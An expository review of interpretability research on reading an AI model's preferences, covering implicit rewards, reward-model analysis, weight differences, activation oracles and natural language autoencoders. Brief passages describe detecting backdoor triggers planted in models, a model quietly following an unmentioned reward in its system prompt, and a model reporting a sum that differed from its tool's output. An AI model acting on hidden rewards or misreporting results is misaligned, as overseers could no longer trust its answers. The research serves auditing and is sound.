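In a common form of post-training, people pick the better of two answers, and a reward model (a network that scores answers) learns to predict their picks. The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used a known result about where this process ends if it succeeds completely:

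$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the trained model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability in the reference model (the model before this training), $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

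$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. The remaining term, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is the implicit reward, which measures how much more probable training made an answer.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. Answer 1 has a log-probability of −10 in the trained model and −14 in the reference model, while answer 2 has −12 and −11. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 for answer 1 and 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1 for answer 2. The gap is 0.5, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability of 0.62 that the judges behind the training would prefer answer 1.

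The answer with the higher implicit reward is not always the one the model is more likely to give. If answer 1 had a log-probability of −17 before training and −13 after, its reward would still be 0.4, but the trained model would give answer 2 about 2.7 times as often. Training would have made answer 1 much more likely, but from such a low starting point that it remained less likely than answer 2.

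Rafailov and colleagues used the formula to train models directly on people's picks, without a separate reward model. Its weakness for inspection is that it gives an implicit reward for any trained model, because any trained model is the ideal result of training on some reward. A model fine-tuned on recipes has an implicit reward for recipes, even if nobody judged anything. To interpret the implicit reward as people's preferences, a researcher has to assume that the training used those people's judgements and came close to its ideal end point, that the judgements follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and that the reference is the model from which training started. The researcher also needs $\beta$, because a wrong value changes the apparent strength of the preference, though not the ranking. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the probability in the example would be 0.73.

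### Where the implicit reward goes wrong

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested how well implicit rewards carry over to new answers. They trained pairs of reward models, each pair from the same language model and on the same judgements. One model in each pair used the implicit reward, and the other was an ordinary explicit reward model, which computes a weighted sum of the activations at the end of the answer, much as a linear probe does.

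In Razin and colleagues' simplest experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the training favoured four ways of agreeing over four ways of disagreeing. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned this preference perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers without changing their meaning, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, averaged over four small language models.

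That is far worse than guessing, because the probabilities of all the possible tokens at a position must sum to one. Training that makes "yes" more likely therefore makes other tokens less likely, and much of the loss can fall on close alternatives such as "absolutely". Training against "no" can likewise make "nope" more likely. An explicit reward model avoids this because answers with similar meanings produce similar activations.

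The effect was milder with real chat data and six models of up to eight billion weights. Implicit reward models were again less reliable than explicit ones when the answers were paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. But they did as well or better on maths and code, so the weakness has more to do with wording than subject. Anyone who uses an implicit reward to find out what a model learned to favour should therefore try many phrasings of each answer.

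Razin and colleagues also found that a model can record a preference that never shows in its answers. They trained a model with one billion weights to favour correct solutions to a route-finding puzzle (visit every point of a network once and return to the start). Its implicit reward was higher for the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, but the model couldn't produce any correct routes. This is possible because the probability of a correct answer can grow many times over and still be close to zero. Comparing the model before and after training can therefore reveal a preference that sampling its answers would miss.

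### Can a reward be read from logits alone?

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a general-purpose reward model, and that researchers can extract it without a reference model or any human judgements.

The argument treats writing as a series of choices, one per token. Suppose that the people who wrote the training text were choosing tokens to earn some unknown reward, with a little randomness. Recovering such a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. One method looks for a function $Q(s,a)$, the long-run value of writing token $a$ after text $s$, and assumes that writers choose tokens with softmax probabilities based on $Q$. The best $Q$ is the one that makes the observed text most probable. But next-token prediction has exactly this goal, with logits in the place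 of $Q$. So the logits of a trained model are a solution, and the reward for one token follows from them:

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\alpha\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$$

Here $s'$ is the text after adding the token, and $\alpha$ plays the role of temperature.

The mathematics is fairly secure. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves a matching result for models fine-tuned on example answers, and *LC-ERD* (2026) restates the equivalence and builds a training method on it. What the result means is less clear, because when the rewards for all the tokens in an answer are added up, most terms cancel:

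$$R(x,y)=\alpha\log\pi(y\mid x)+V(x)$$

The second term depends only on the prompt, so the recovered reward ranks answers only by their probability under the model. In the earlier example, the reference model's logits would rank answer 2 first, because −11 is higher than −14. For answers of equal length, this is the same as ranking by Rafailov and colleagues' implicit reward with a reference model that gives every token equal probability. The recovered reward therefore counts everything the model learned as a preference, including grammar and word frequency.

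Li and colleagues accept that answers that occur often in the training data get a higher reward. This is a problem if the aim is to find out what people value. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model of human writing has to make it probable, but few of the writers would want an assistant to repeat it. The derivation avoids this problem only by assuming that the writers were already choosing the best text, or nearly the best, by a single standard. That assumption doesn't fit well with text from millions of people who wanted different things.

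The method nevertheless did well in tests. On RM-Bench, rewards from the logits of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picked the better of two answers 70.2% of the time. The best of four trained reward models scored 70.1%, and the best other training-free method scored 64.6%. On the hardest pairs, the logits scored 49.4%, which is no better than chance, but most of the trained models did no better.

But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a poor test of the theory because its developers had already trained it on preference data. Its logits reflect that training as well as next-token prediction, so a good score can't show that the preferences were there from pretraining. A fairer test would use the pretrained version.

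The recovered reward also changes with the prompt. Li and colleagues gave the model instructions for one of four fields and tested it on people's preferences in each. It agreed with the academic preferences 76.9% of the time when given instructions for academic answers, but only 30.4% of the time when given instructions for entertainment. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage because users can choose the standard of judgement. But it raises the persona problem again for anyone trying to find the preferences stored in the weights, since the same weights can rank the same answers in opposite orders under different prompts.

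Li and colleagues also trained a maths model to maximise its own recovered reward, and its average score on five tests rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. Because that reward is the log-probability, the training mostly makes the model give its most probable answers more often. This can help in maths because a model's most probable answer is often better than a random one, but it doesn't require the model to have any standard for judging answers beyond its existing tendencies. Li and colleagues warn that the procedure could amplify the model's existing biases and false beliefs, and they describe their results as initial. They also acknowledge that many different rewards would explain the same behaviour, so their guarantees cover comparisons between answers and not the rewards themselves.

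*Insights from the Inverse* (2024) takes a more direct approach by training a small reward layer to explain the outputs of a post-trained model. The layer computes a weighted sum of activations, so researchers can inspect it afterwards. However, training penalises the layer for scoring toxic outputs above non-toxic ones, so the researchers supply part of the preference they are trying to find.

### What reward models contain

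Explicit reward models are easier to inspect because they output a preference directly, as one number per answer. They usually aren't released with the assistant they helped to train, but they record what its training rewarded. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion weights. They gave each model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

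The rankings differed considerably, even between two reward models from the same developer. One, built on Gemma 2, ranked "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, and slurs and words for violent crimes at the bottom. The other, built on Llama 3.2, ranked "freedom" first and "opportunity" and "discovery" highly, and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues interpret these lists as reflecting different training aims, harmlessness for the Gemma model and helpfulness for the Llama model.

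Words for some groups of people also scored very low. In the Llama-based model, "homosexuals" ranked below nearly all the fragments of code. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear mostly in answers that the human judges rejected, so the model learned to penalise the words themselves instead of their use in insults. If so, the model learned a preference no judge held. Their method can't confirm this explanation because it doesn't examine the training data.

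Reward models also tended to give higher scores to more common words, and for many models this held even after the researchers controlled for how positive the words were. Scoring responses doesn't require a bias towards common words, so the bias may come from the language model that the reward model started from, which learned to give common words higher probability before the preference training.

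The 2025 study offers only weak evidence that reward models also inherit values from their base models. In a regression on how similarly the ten models ranked tokens, the effect of sharing a base model narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p < 0.10), while closeness on a public leaderboard explained most of the similarity. A follow-up by the same group, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), provides much stronger evidence. Reward models built on Llama favoured words related to agency, such as achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma favoured words related to communion, such as love and friendship. The difference remained when the researchers trained both kinds on identical preference data in the same way, and they traced it to the logits of the pretrained models.

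A model's preferences aren't only a record of the judgements it was trained on. This fits Berg and Kaiser's finding that OLMo-2-32B distinguished good states from bad before post-training taught it to act on the difference. Comparing the weights before and after post-training could miss preferences the model already had.

One-word answers are an unusual test, though. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) object that it is unclear how these results extend to the prompts people actually write. Reward models learn from whole answers, and how they score a stray piece of code as the answer to a question about greatness may have little influence on any assistant. Christian and colleagues did find similar biases in longer sequences of tokens. They also tried the more obvious method of ranking tokens by finished assistants' log-probabilities, but common openings such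 as "The" and "A" came out on top, which shows why a high log-probability is a poor sign of a preference.

### A reward model built to be readable

Rather than interpret a finished reward model, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one whose score is a sum over SAE features:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_i z_i w_i$$

Here $z_i$ is how active feature $i$ is at the end of the answer, and $w_i$ is how much that feature counts. They trained the SAE at the middle layer of a Llama 3 model and removed all the later layers. Then they kept the SAE fixed and trained the $w_i$ and the earlier layers on a public dataset of about 80,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

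The preferences can then be listed. A feature labelled "calculations and programming" has a weight of +0.00080, one labelled "ethical considerations" +0.00071, and one labelled "harmful actions and advice" −0.00088. Making the model readable didn't make it less accurate. The largest version, with 4.3 billion weights, scored 73.6 on the benchmark RewardBench 2, against 72.3 for GPT-4.1 acting as a judge.

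When the researchers multiplied the $w_i$ of one safety feature by a constant, scores rose for good answers to unsafe requests and barely changed for anything else. Under the formula, changing a weight must change the score wherever the feature is active, so the test only adds evidence that this feature is active on the right answers.

The labels call for the same caution as other SAE labels. One of the three example passages for "ethical considerations" is an offer to help with any further questions. The feature may partly detect polite closing lines, in which case the reward model would be rewarding politeness that is labeled as ethics. The method explains only reward models built this way, not existing ones. It also can't show whether an assistant trained on these scores ends up with the same preferences.

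### Checking against the training data

If a model learned its preferences from human judgements, those judgements show what it could have learned. Movva and colleagues developed a way to summarise them. They trained an SAE on the difference between the embeddings (vectors from a text encoder) of the two answers in each pair. The SAE had 32 features, about four of them active for any pair. They had a language model describe each feature in words, and used a regression to estimate how much the feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

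They applied this to seven public datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The preferences differed widely:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
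| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Stresses sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

People who vote on LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots, tended to choose answers that complied with a request over refusals, even when the request was toxic. The judges for HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, favoured refusing toxic requests. Developers often mix datasets, so they may train a model on both preferences at once.

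Across the datasets, the features captured on average 67% of what a trained reward model could predict beyond chance, leaving about a third unexplained. In one dataset where judges wrote down their reasons, 60.4% of the reasons matched at least one of the features active for the pair being judged, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

It also shows how a model can learn a preference that nobody has. The judges in Community Alignment seem to penalise answers that mention sustainability, yet 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues conclude that the answers brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant. A reward model trained on these votes could learn to dislike the subject itself. As with the words for groups of people, inspection might then correctly find a preference in the model that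 its judges don't hold.

The regression shows only correlations, but Movva and colleagues also tested what a model learns from one of the features, the preference against refusals. They trained a reward model with three billion weights on the LMArena votes, and it preferred the safe answer in 8.9% of safety questions, compared with 25% for guessing. When they reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs that showed this preference most strongly, the figure rose to 46.2%, and the model's other abilities didn't decline.

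Analysing the preference data would be a useful check on methods for inspecting models. A model can't learn a preference about a feature from a dataset in which that feature never differs between the two answers being compared. If inspection finds such a preference, it must have come from pretraining or another stage, or the finding is wrong. This check is difficult because developers of leading models rarely publish the preference judgements they train on.

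### Comparing the weights directly

The simplest way to compare weights before and after training is to measure how much each layer changed. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues fine-tuned four small models, the largest with two billion weights. In each model they selected the five feed-forward blocks that had changed most, which were mostly in the deepest layers. They trained probes on SAE activations from those blocks to predict the feedback a text would have received.

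For models trained to be either helpful or toxic, the probes distinguished good feedback from bad at least 99.8% of the time. But a probe could do this just by detecting toxic text. Training the same probe on the model before fine-tuning would have been a better test. In another task, the reward depended on scores that people had given individual words, such as "marvelous" or "dreadful". The probes usually got the sign right, but their estimates barely correlated with the scores (0.02 to 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). Either the models hadn't learned such fine distinctions or the probes couldn't detect them.

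The size of a change doesn't show what changed. Spectral analysis gives a more detailed picture by splitting the difference between a layer's new and old weight matrices into simple parts, ordered by size:

$$W_{\text{new}}-W_{\text{old}}=\sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

In each part, $v_i$ is a pattern in the layer's input that now has a new effect, $u_i$ is what the layer adds in response, and $s_i$ is the strength of that effect. If fine-tuning had only made a layer add the direction for refusal when its input contains the direction for weapons, there would be a single part, with the weapons direction as $v$ and the refusal direction as $u$. Real fine-tuning produces many parts, and they needn't match single concepts.

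Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, studied mostly models with seven or eight billion weights and found that the largest directions of weight change from fine-tuning often correspond to newly learned behaviour. By monitoring activations along these directions, they blocked up to 100% of attacks that used a secret trigger planted in a model, with false alarms in under 1.2% of cases. In ordinary assistants, the directions corresponded to subjects that fine-tuning seems to have focused on, including marketing strategies and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. These are topics and skills rather than preferences, since a model trained to write marketing plans need not favour them over anything else.

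Fine-tuning on a single subject leaves especially clear traces. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) recorded models' activations on the first few tokens of unrelated text, before and after such training, and took the difference. Adding this difference to a fine-tuned model's activations made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data. This worked on models with 1 to 32 billion weights, the largest scale of any method here, though it detects the change in weights indirectly, through activations. The traces can reveal the subject of a preference that training instilled, but a separate test of the model's choices is needed to show whether it now favours that subject, and how strongly. The traces also largely disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. Since real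 post-training covers many subjects, its traces are probably much harder to read.

Bushnaq and colleagues used parameter decomposition, which splits up the weights of a single model and so doesn't need an earlier version of it. Spectral analysis orders its parts by size, whereas parameter decomposition looks for parts that the model uses separately, which should make them better candidates for individual mechanisms. A preference might appear as a set of parts that affect the output whenever the model compares options.

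Nobody has yet shown what a model's weights record of the preferences it was trained on. Bushnaq and colleagues' language model, with 67 million weights, is probably too small to have coherent preferences, since Mazeika and colleagues' probes for utility were still near chance in a model with a billion weights. Cao and colleagues studied Qwen-3-8B, and models of that size do have measurable preferences, but they aimed to describe how weights read and write features, not to explain the model's choices.

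Buchanan and Foster retrained Llama 3.1 (8B) models towards chosen attitudes to risk, and these models are a suitable test case for methods that read preferences from weights. Researchers know the training formula, have the weights from before the retraining, and can measure the result in the models' choices. Such a method should be able to find the penalty for risk in these models, and to distinguish the version that is nearly indifferent to risk from the more cautious one without prompting either.

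## Can a model's internal state be put into words?

After installing a preference in a model, researchers can also use it to test the much simpler method of asking the model what it prefers. Freedman and Toni found that models often misdescribe their ordinary decisions. Some researchers have therefore trained models to describe themselves more accurately, while others have trained a second model to turn activations into words.

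### Asking for known decision weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. "Macbeth" always chose between condos, for instance, and "Thor" between refrigerators. The two options differed on five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five random decision weights between −100 and +100. (These are separate from the weights that make up the model.) The character then picked the option $o$ with the higher score:

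$$\text{score}(o)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i\,o_i$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the decision weight for attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is the option's value on that attribute, put on a common scale. A character with a large positive weight for floor area and a negative one for ceiling height would want a big condo with low ceilings.

The models trained on 50 choices per character and never saw the weights behind those choices. To find out what the models had learned, the researchers gave them new choices and inferred decision weights from the answers. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models' reports correlated with the inferred weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

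This is a rare test of self-report in which researchers know what the right answer should be and a model can't reach it by common sense. Because the weights were random, a character was as likely to hate high ceilings as to love them, so a model couldn't reliably guess its answer from the fact that most people like them. Without the fine-tuning, the same models gave reports that correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with the fine-tuned models' decision weights. The fine-tuned models also couldn't have worked out the answer from their own choices, because the conversations didn't contain any.

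Training on accurate reports made the models' own reports much more accurate. Plunkett and colleagues gave the models the correct decision weights for half of the characters, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best result for people in similar experiments (about 0.80). GPT-4o's reports accounted for 55% of the variation in its decision weights, up from 29%.

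The improvement also extended to 100 new characters with no installed preferences, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals. For these, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. But this is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense about what people like could shape both the choices and the reports. The researchers didn't test whether the training helps models describe anything other than choices between options with several attributes.

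It isn't clear how the models produce their reports. They may read something off their own activations, or the fine-tuning may have taught them to state the right numbers while teaching them to choose. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on this. The decision weights belonged to characters, so the experiment doesn't show how well the default assistant can describe its own preferences.

### Training a model to read activations

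An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues built them for four models, including Llama 3.3 (70B) and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each oracle was a retrained copy of the model it was meant to read.

The researchers run the original model on some text and save its activations. They then give the oracle a prompt that contains a placeholder for each saved activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, they add the saved activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at the placeholder:

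$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the one already there, so activations from any layer enter the oracle with similar strength. The oracle then processes them together with the question.

The training set had about a million examples. In some, a hidden instruction had given an assistant a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle had to describe the assistant's behaviour from its activations. In others, the oracle had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the rest, it had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations.

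To test whether oracles can find information that isn't in the prompt, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the original models on the biographies of 100 invented people, each with a favourite food, sport, drink and so on. They gave a copy only the words "My name is" and one of the names, then asked the oracle about that person. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a model without oracle training. The oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35% of the time.

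These scores are low, but the information may not have been easy to find. The fine-tuned models correctly answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people, but did little better than chance when the same questions called for a yes or no. The oracles did better than earlier white-box tools at exposing secrets that researchers had trained models to keep. However, they often guess wrong, and their wrong guesses look like their right ones because nobody trained them to express doubt.

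An oracle can also answer correctly without learning anything about the model. It may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tasks, descriptions of activations contained only information that the describing model could have got from the input text.

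This would be especially hard to notice with preferences. Suppose researchers ask an oracle which of two portfolios a model favours. The oracle could recover both portfolios from the activations and choose one itself. Because the oracle began as a copy of the model, it would often make the same choice, and its answer would look like a successful reading.

### From activation to text and back

Training an oracle requires questions whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to do without them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two adapted copies of the model under study:

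- The verbaliser receives a single activation vector, which takes the place of one word in its prompt, and writes four or five short passages describing it.
- The reconstructor sees only those passages and tries to reproduce the original vector. It contains the model's layers up to the one under study, plus a final linear step.

Training minimises the average squared distance between the original vector and the reconstruction:

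$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2,\qquad z\sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the explanation that the verbaliser $\mathrm{AV}$ writes, and $\mathrm{AR}$ is the reconstructor. According to Anthropic's announcement of the method, nobody can check directly whether an explanation is accurate, so the researchers count it as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

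Training starts with summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. The verbaliser then writes new explanations, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write the kind that give a good reconstruction. The reconstructor learns from the same explanations, and a penalty stops the verbaliser from drifting too far from its starting style. The loss doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs without the summaries, the text turned to gibberish even as the reconstructions improved.

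The researchers measure quality by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

A reconstructor that always guessed the average activation $\bar h$ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The summaries alone gave about 0.3 to 0.4, while fully trained NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, so the two copies don't seem to use a hidden code.

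The missing 20% to 40% could easily include a preference. The push that controlled Gemma-3-27B's choices between tasks made up only about 0.4% of a typical activation's squared length, so a verbaliser could leave a signal of that size out of every explanation and lose almost no reward.

An NLA has the advantage of not being asked a question, so it has no cue for constructing a plausible answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

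NLAs can also suggest causes researchers wouldn't have thought to ask about. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA explanations repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker well before the model wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

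### Editing an explanation to change the model

If an explanation describes something the model uses, editing the explanation should make it possible to change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a rhyming couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 usually ends the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's explanation at the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit.

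They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation and replaced related words to match, such as "carrots" with "cheese". Then they ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other. The difference was a steering vector, which they added to the activation at the end of the first line.

When the added vector was at least half as long as the activation, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering worked about half the time, and some of the lines it produced were odd. Adding a vector that long also changes the activation a lot, and a vector built from the word "mouse" might make the model write about mice without affecting any plan.

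Another experiment avoids this last problem and relates more closely to preferences. A system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user then asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the explanations, changing the reward for even numbers to a penalty, and steered the model with the difference between the two versions at a single token in the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when steered with a random vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captures a belief that influences the model's choice of number.

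Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the state affects the choice but argue that it doesn't have to be a belief. The vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may react as it would if told in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. A representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards one kind of output, would respond to the steering in the same way. Small changes to the prompt also altered the behaviour, and the experiment didn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

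A test of the same kind of editing by outside researchers on Gemma-3-27B shows why the choice of control matters. They took 65 maths problems that the model got wrong, edited the apparent mistake out of each explanation, and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions. This corrected 11 answers. As a control, they steered with a vector made for a different problem, which corrected 10, so most of the effect probably came from disturbing the model rather than from fixing the mistake in the explanation.

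### How often explanations are false

NLA explanations often include confabulations, which are fluent statements that are false about the model or its input. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in the four NLAs Anthropic released for open models. They had a language model split each explanation into separate claims and compare these with the original model's input text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims contradicted the text or had no support in it, and these claims made up more than half of the words in the explanations.

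A typical error involved a text about the musician Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. An explanation from an NLA that Lek and colleagues trained themselves gave the real name as "Kristopher Ellis" and then as "Tracy Ellzell". The explanation was right that the text was about someone's real name, but both names were made up.

Explanations like this can still be informative. Given only an explanation from one of the released NLAs, another language model could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The error rate measures how often explanations go beyond the text, which isn't a direct measure of how often they are wrong about the model. For example, a claim about what the model expects to come next may have no support in the text and still describe the activation accurately.

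Researchers disagree about whether more training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for their Claude NLAs. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and badly written passages both increased as the reconstructions improved. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which reinforcement learning reduced the share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%. Zhang and Turner also started one NLA from implausible explanations. Lek and colleagues report that different starting points led to similarly accurate reconstructions, so accurate reconstruction evidently doesn't require plausible text.

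### Why a false claim can earn a reward

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests whether an explanation identifies an activation, and that an explanation can do this without describing the activation correctly. For example, one NLA explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a Korean chronicle that didn't appear in the text. The name probably helped the reconstructor produce roughly the right activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some support for this by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction most on average, but deleting false claims related to the subject worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims.

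The loss can also fail to reward a true statement. Lek and colleagues show that when all the vectors have length 1, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can achieve for an explanation $z$ is

$$2-2\,\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that $z$ could describe. Suppose that activations point one way when a model strongly favours option A and exactly the opposite way when it strongly favours option B. The explanation "the model has a strong preference" would be true in both cases and useful to an auditor. But the two vectors average to zero, so the error stays at its maximum of 2 and the statement earns no reward.

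Lek and colleagues propose a different reward to fix this. Their reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy already hints at A, the reconstructor now benefits from being told that the preference is strong. On three open models, this method produced explanations roughly as informative as those from ordinary NLA training, with less growth in unsupported claims. The new reward still doesn't check any claim against the text.

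Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added such a check. In the last 50 steps of training, a language model rewarded claims that were verifiably true of the text and penalised those that were verifiably false. This improved accuracy substantially, but applying the same reward for longer made the explanations vague. The check makes an NLA more pleasant to use, but it can't cover a claim such as "the model is leaning towards the safer portfolio", and readers who see fewer obvious errors may trust such claims more than they should.

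For now, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generally recommend trusting broad themes over specific details, and trusting claims that recur in the explanations of several nearby tokens. They also recommend checking statements about the input against the input itself, and confirming important findings by another method. In one case, a tool returned 492, a wrong answer to a sum, and Opus 4.6 reported 491. The explanations suggested that the model was using an answer it had computed before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

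The evidence for the first two rules comes from claims about the input, because researchers could check only those. The rules may work less well for claims about preferences, because a verbaliser that is wrong about what assistants like could make the same mistake at every token.

### Predicting what a model would do differently

A preference is partly a fact about what a model would choose if the question were different, so a good explanation of a preference should help predict how the choice would change. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests this. A language model reads a transcript of a model's behaviour and estimates the probability that a given edit to the prompt would change that behaviour. It can call a tool, such as an activation oracle or an NLA, up to five times. The researchers can check the estimate by running the edited prompt.

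Bazzani and Mossing report that several activation-based tools, including NLAs, gave no improvement over reading the transcript alone. The test did not include steering or activation patching, so the result isn't evidence against those methods.

One possible reason, according to Bazzani and Mossing, is that activations contain little information about what a model would do in other circumstances. Their own test is consistent with this. They showed Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark to see whether it had caused the error. A judge then tried to determine this from an NLA explanation. The judge's accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped.

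This can't be the only reason in the case of preferences. Linear probes could predict Gemma's preferences from its activations on one task at a time, so the activations contain information about choices the model hasn't yet faced. It seems more likely that verbalisers leave some of this information out, for instance because describing it does little to improve the reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing raise this possibility too. They found that some abilities got worse later in training even though the reconstructions kept improving.

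NLAs did better on a test that didn't change the prompt. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's historical period or an essay writer's native language. It was usually more accurate when it read NLA explanations of a few of its own activations than when it read the text. So an explanation can reveal information that a model has but doesn't report when asked. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better with only the text.

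### Words a model is ready to say

A simpler tool gives up on sentences and lists single words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words an activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later in the text. To build it, the researchers measured how a small change to the activations at layer $\ell$ changes the vectors in the final layer, and averaged over 1,000 prompts:

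$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Here $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$, and then by the model's last matrix, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens skips the multiplication by $J_\ell$, so it works less well in earlier layers, which represent information differently from the final one. Averaging over many prompts removes effects specific to a single prompt.

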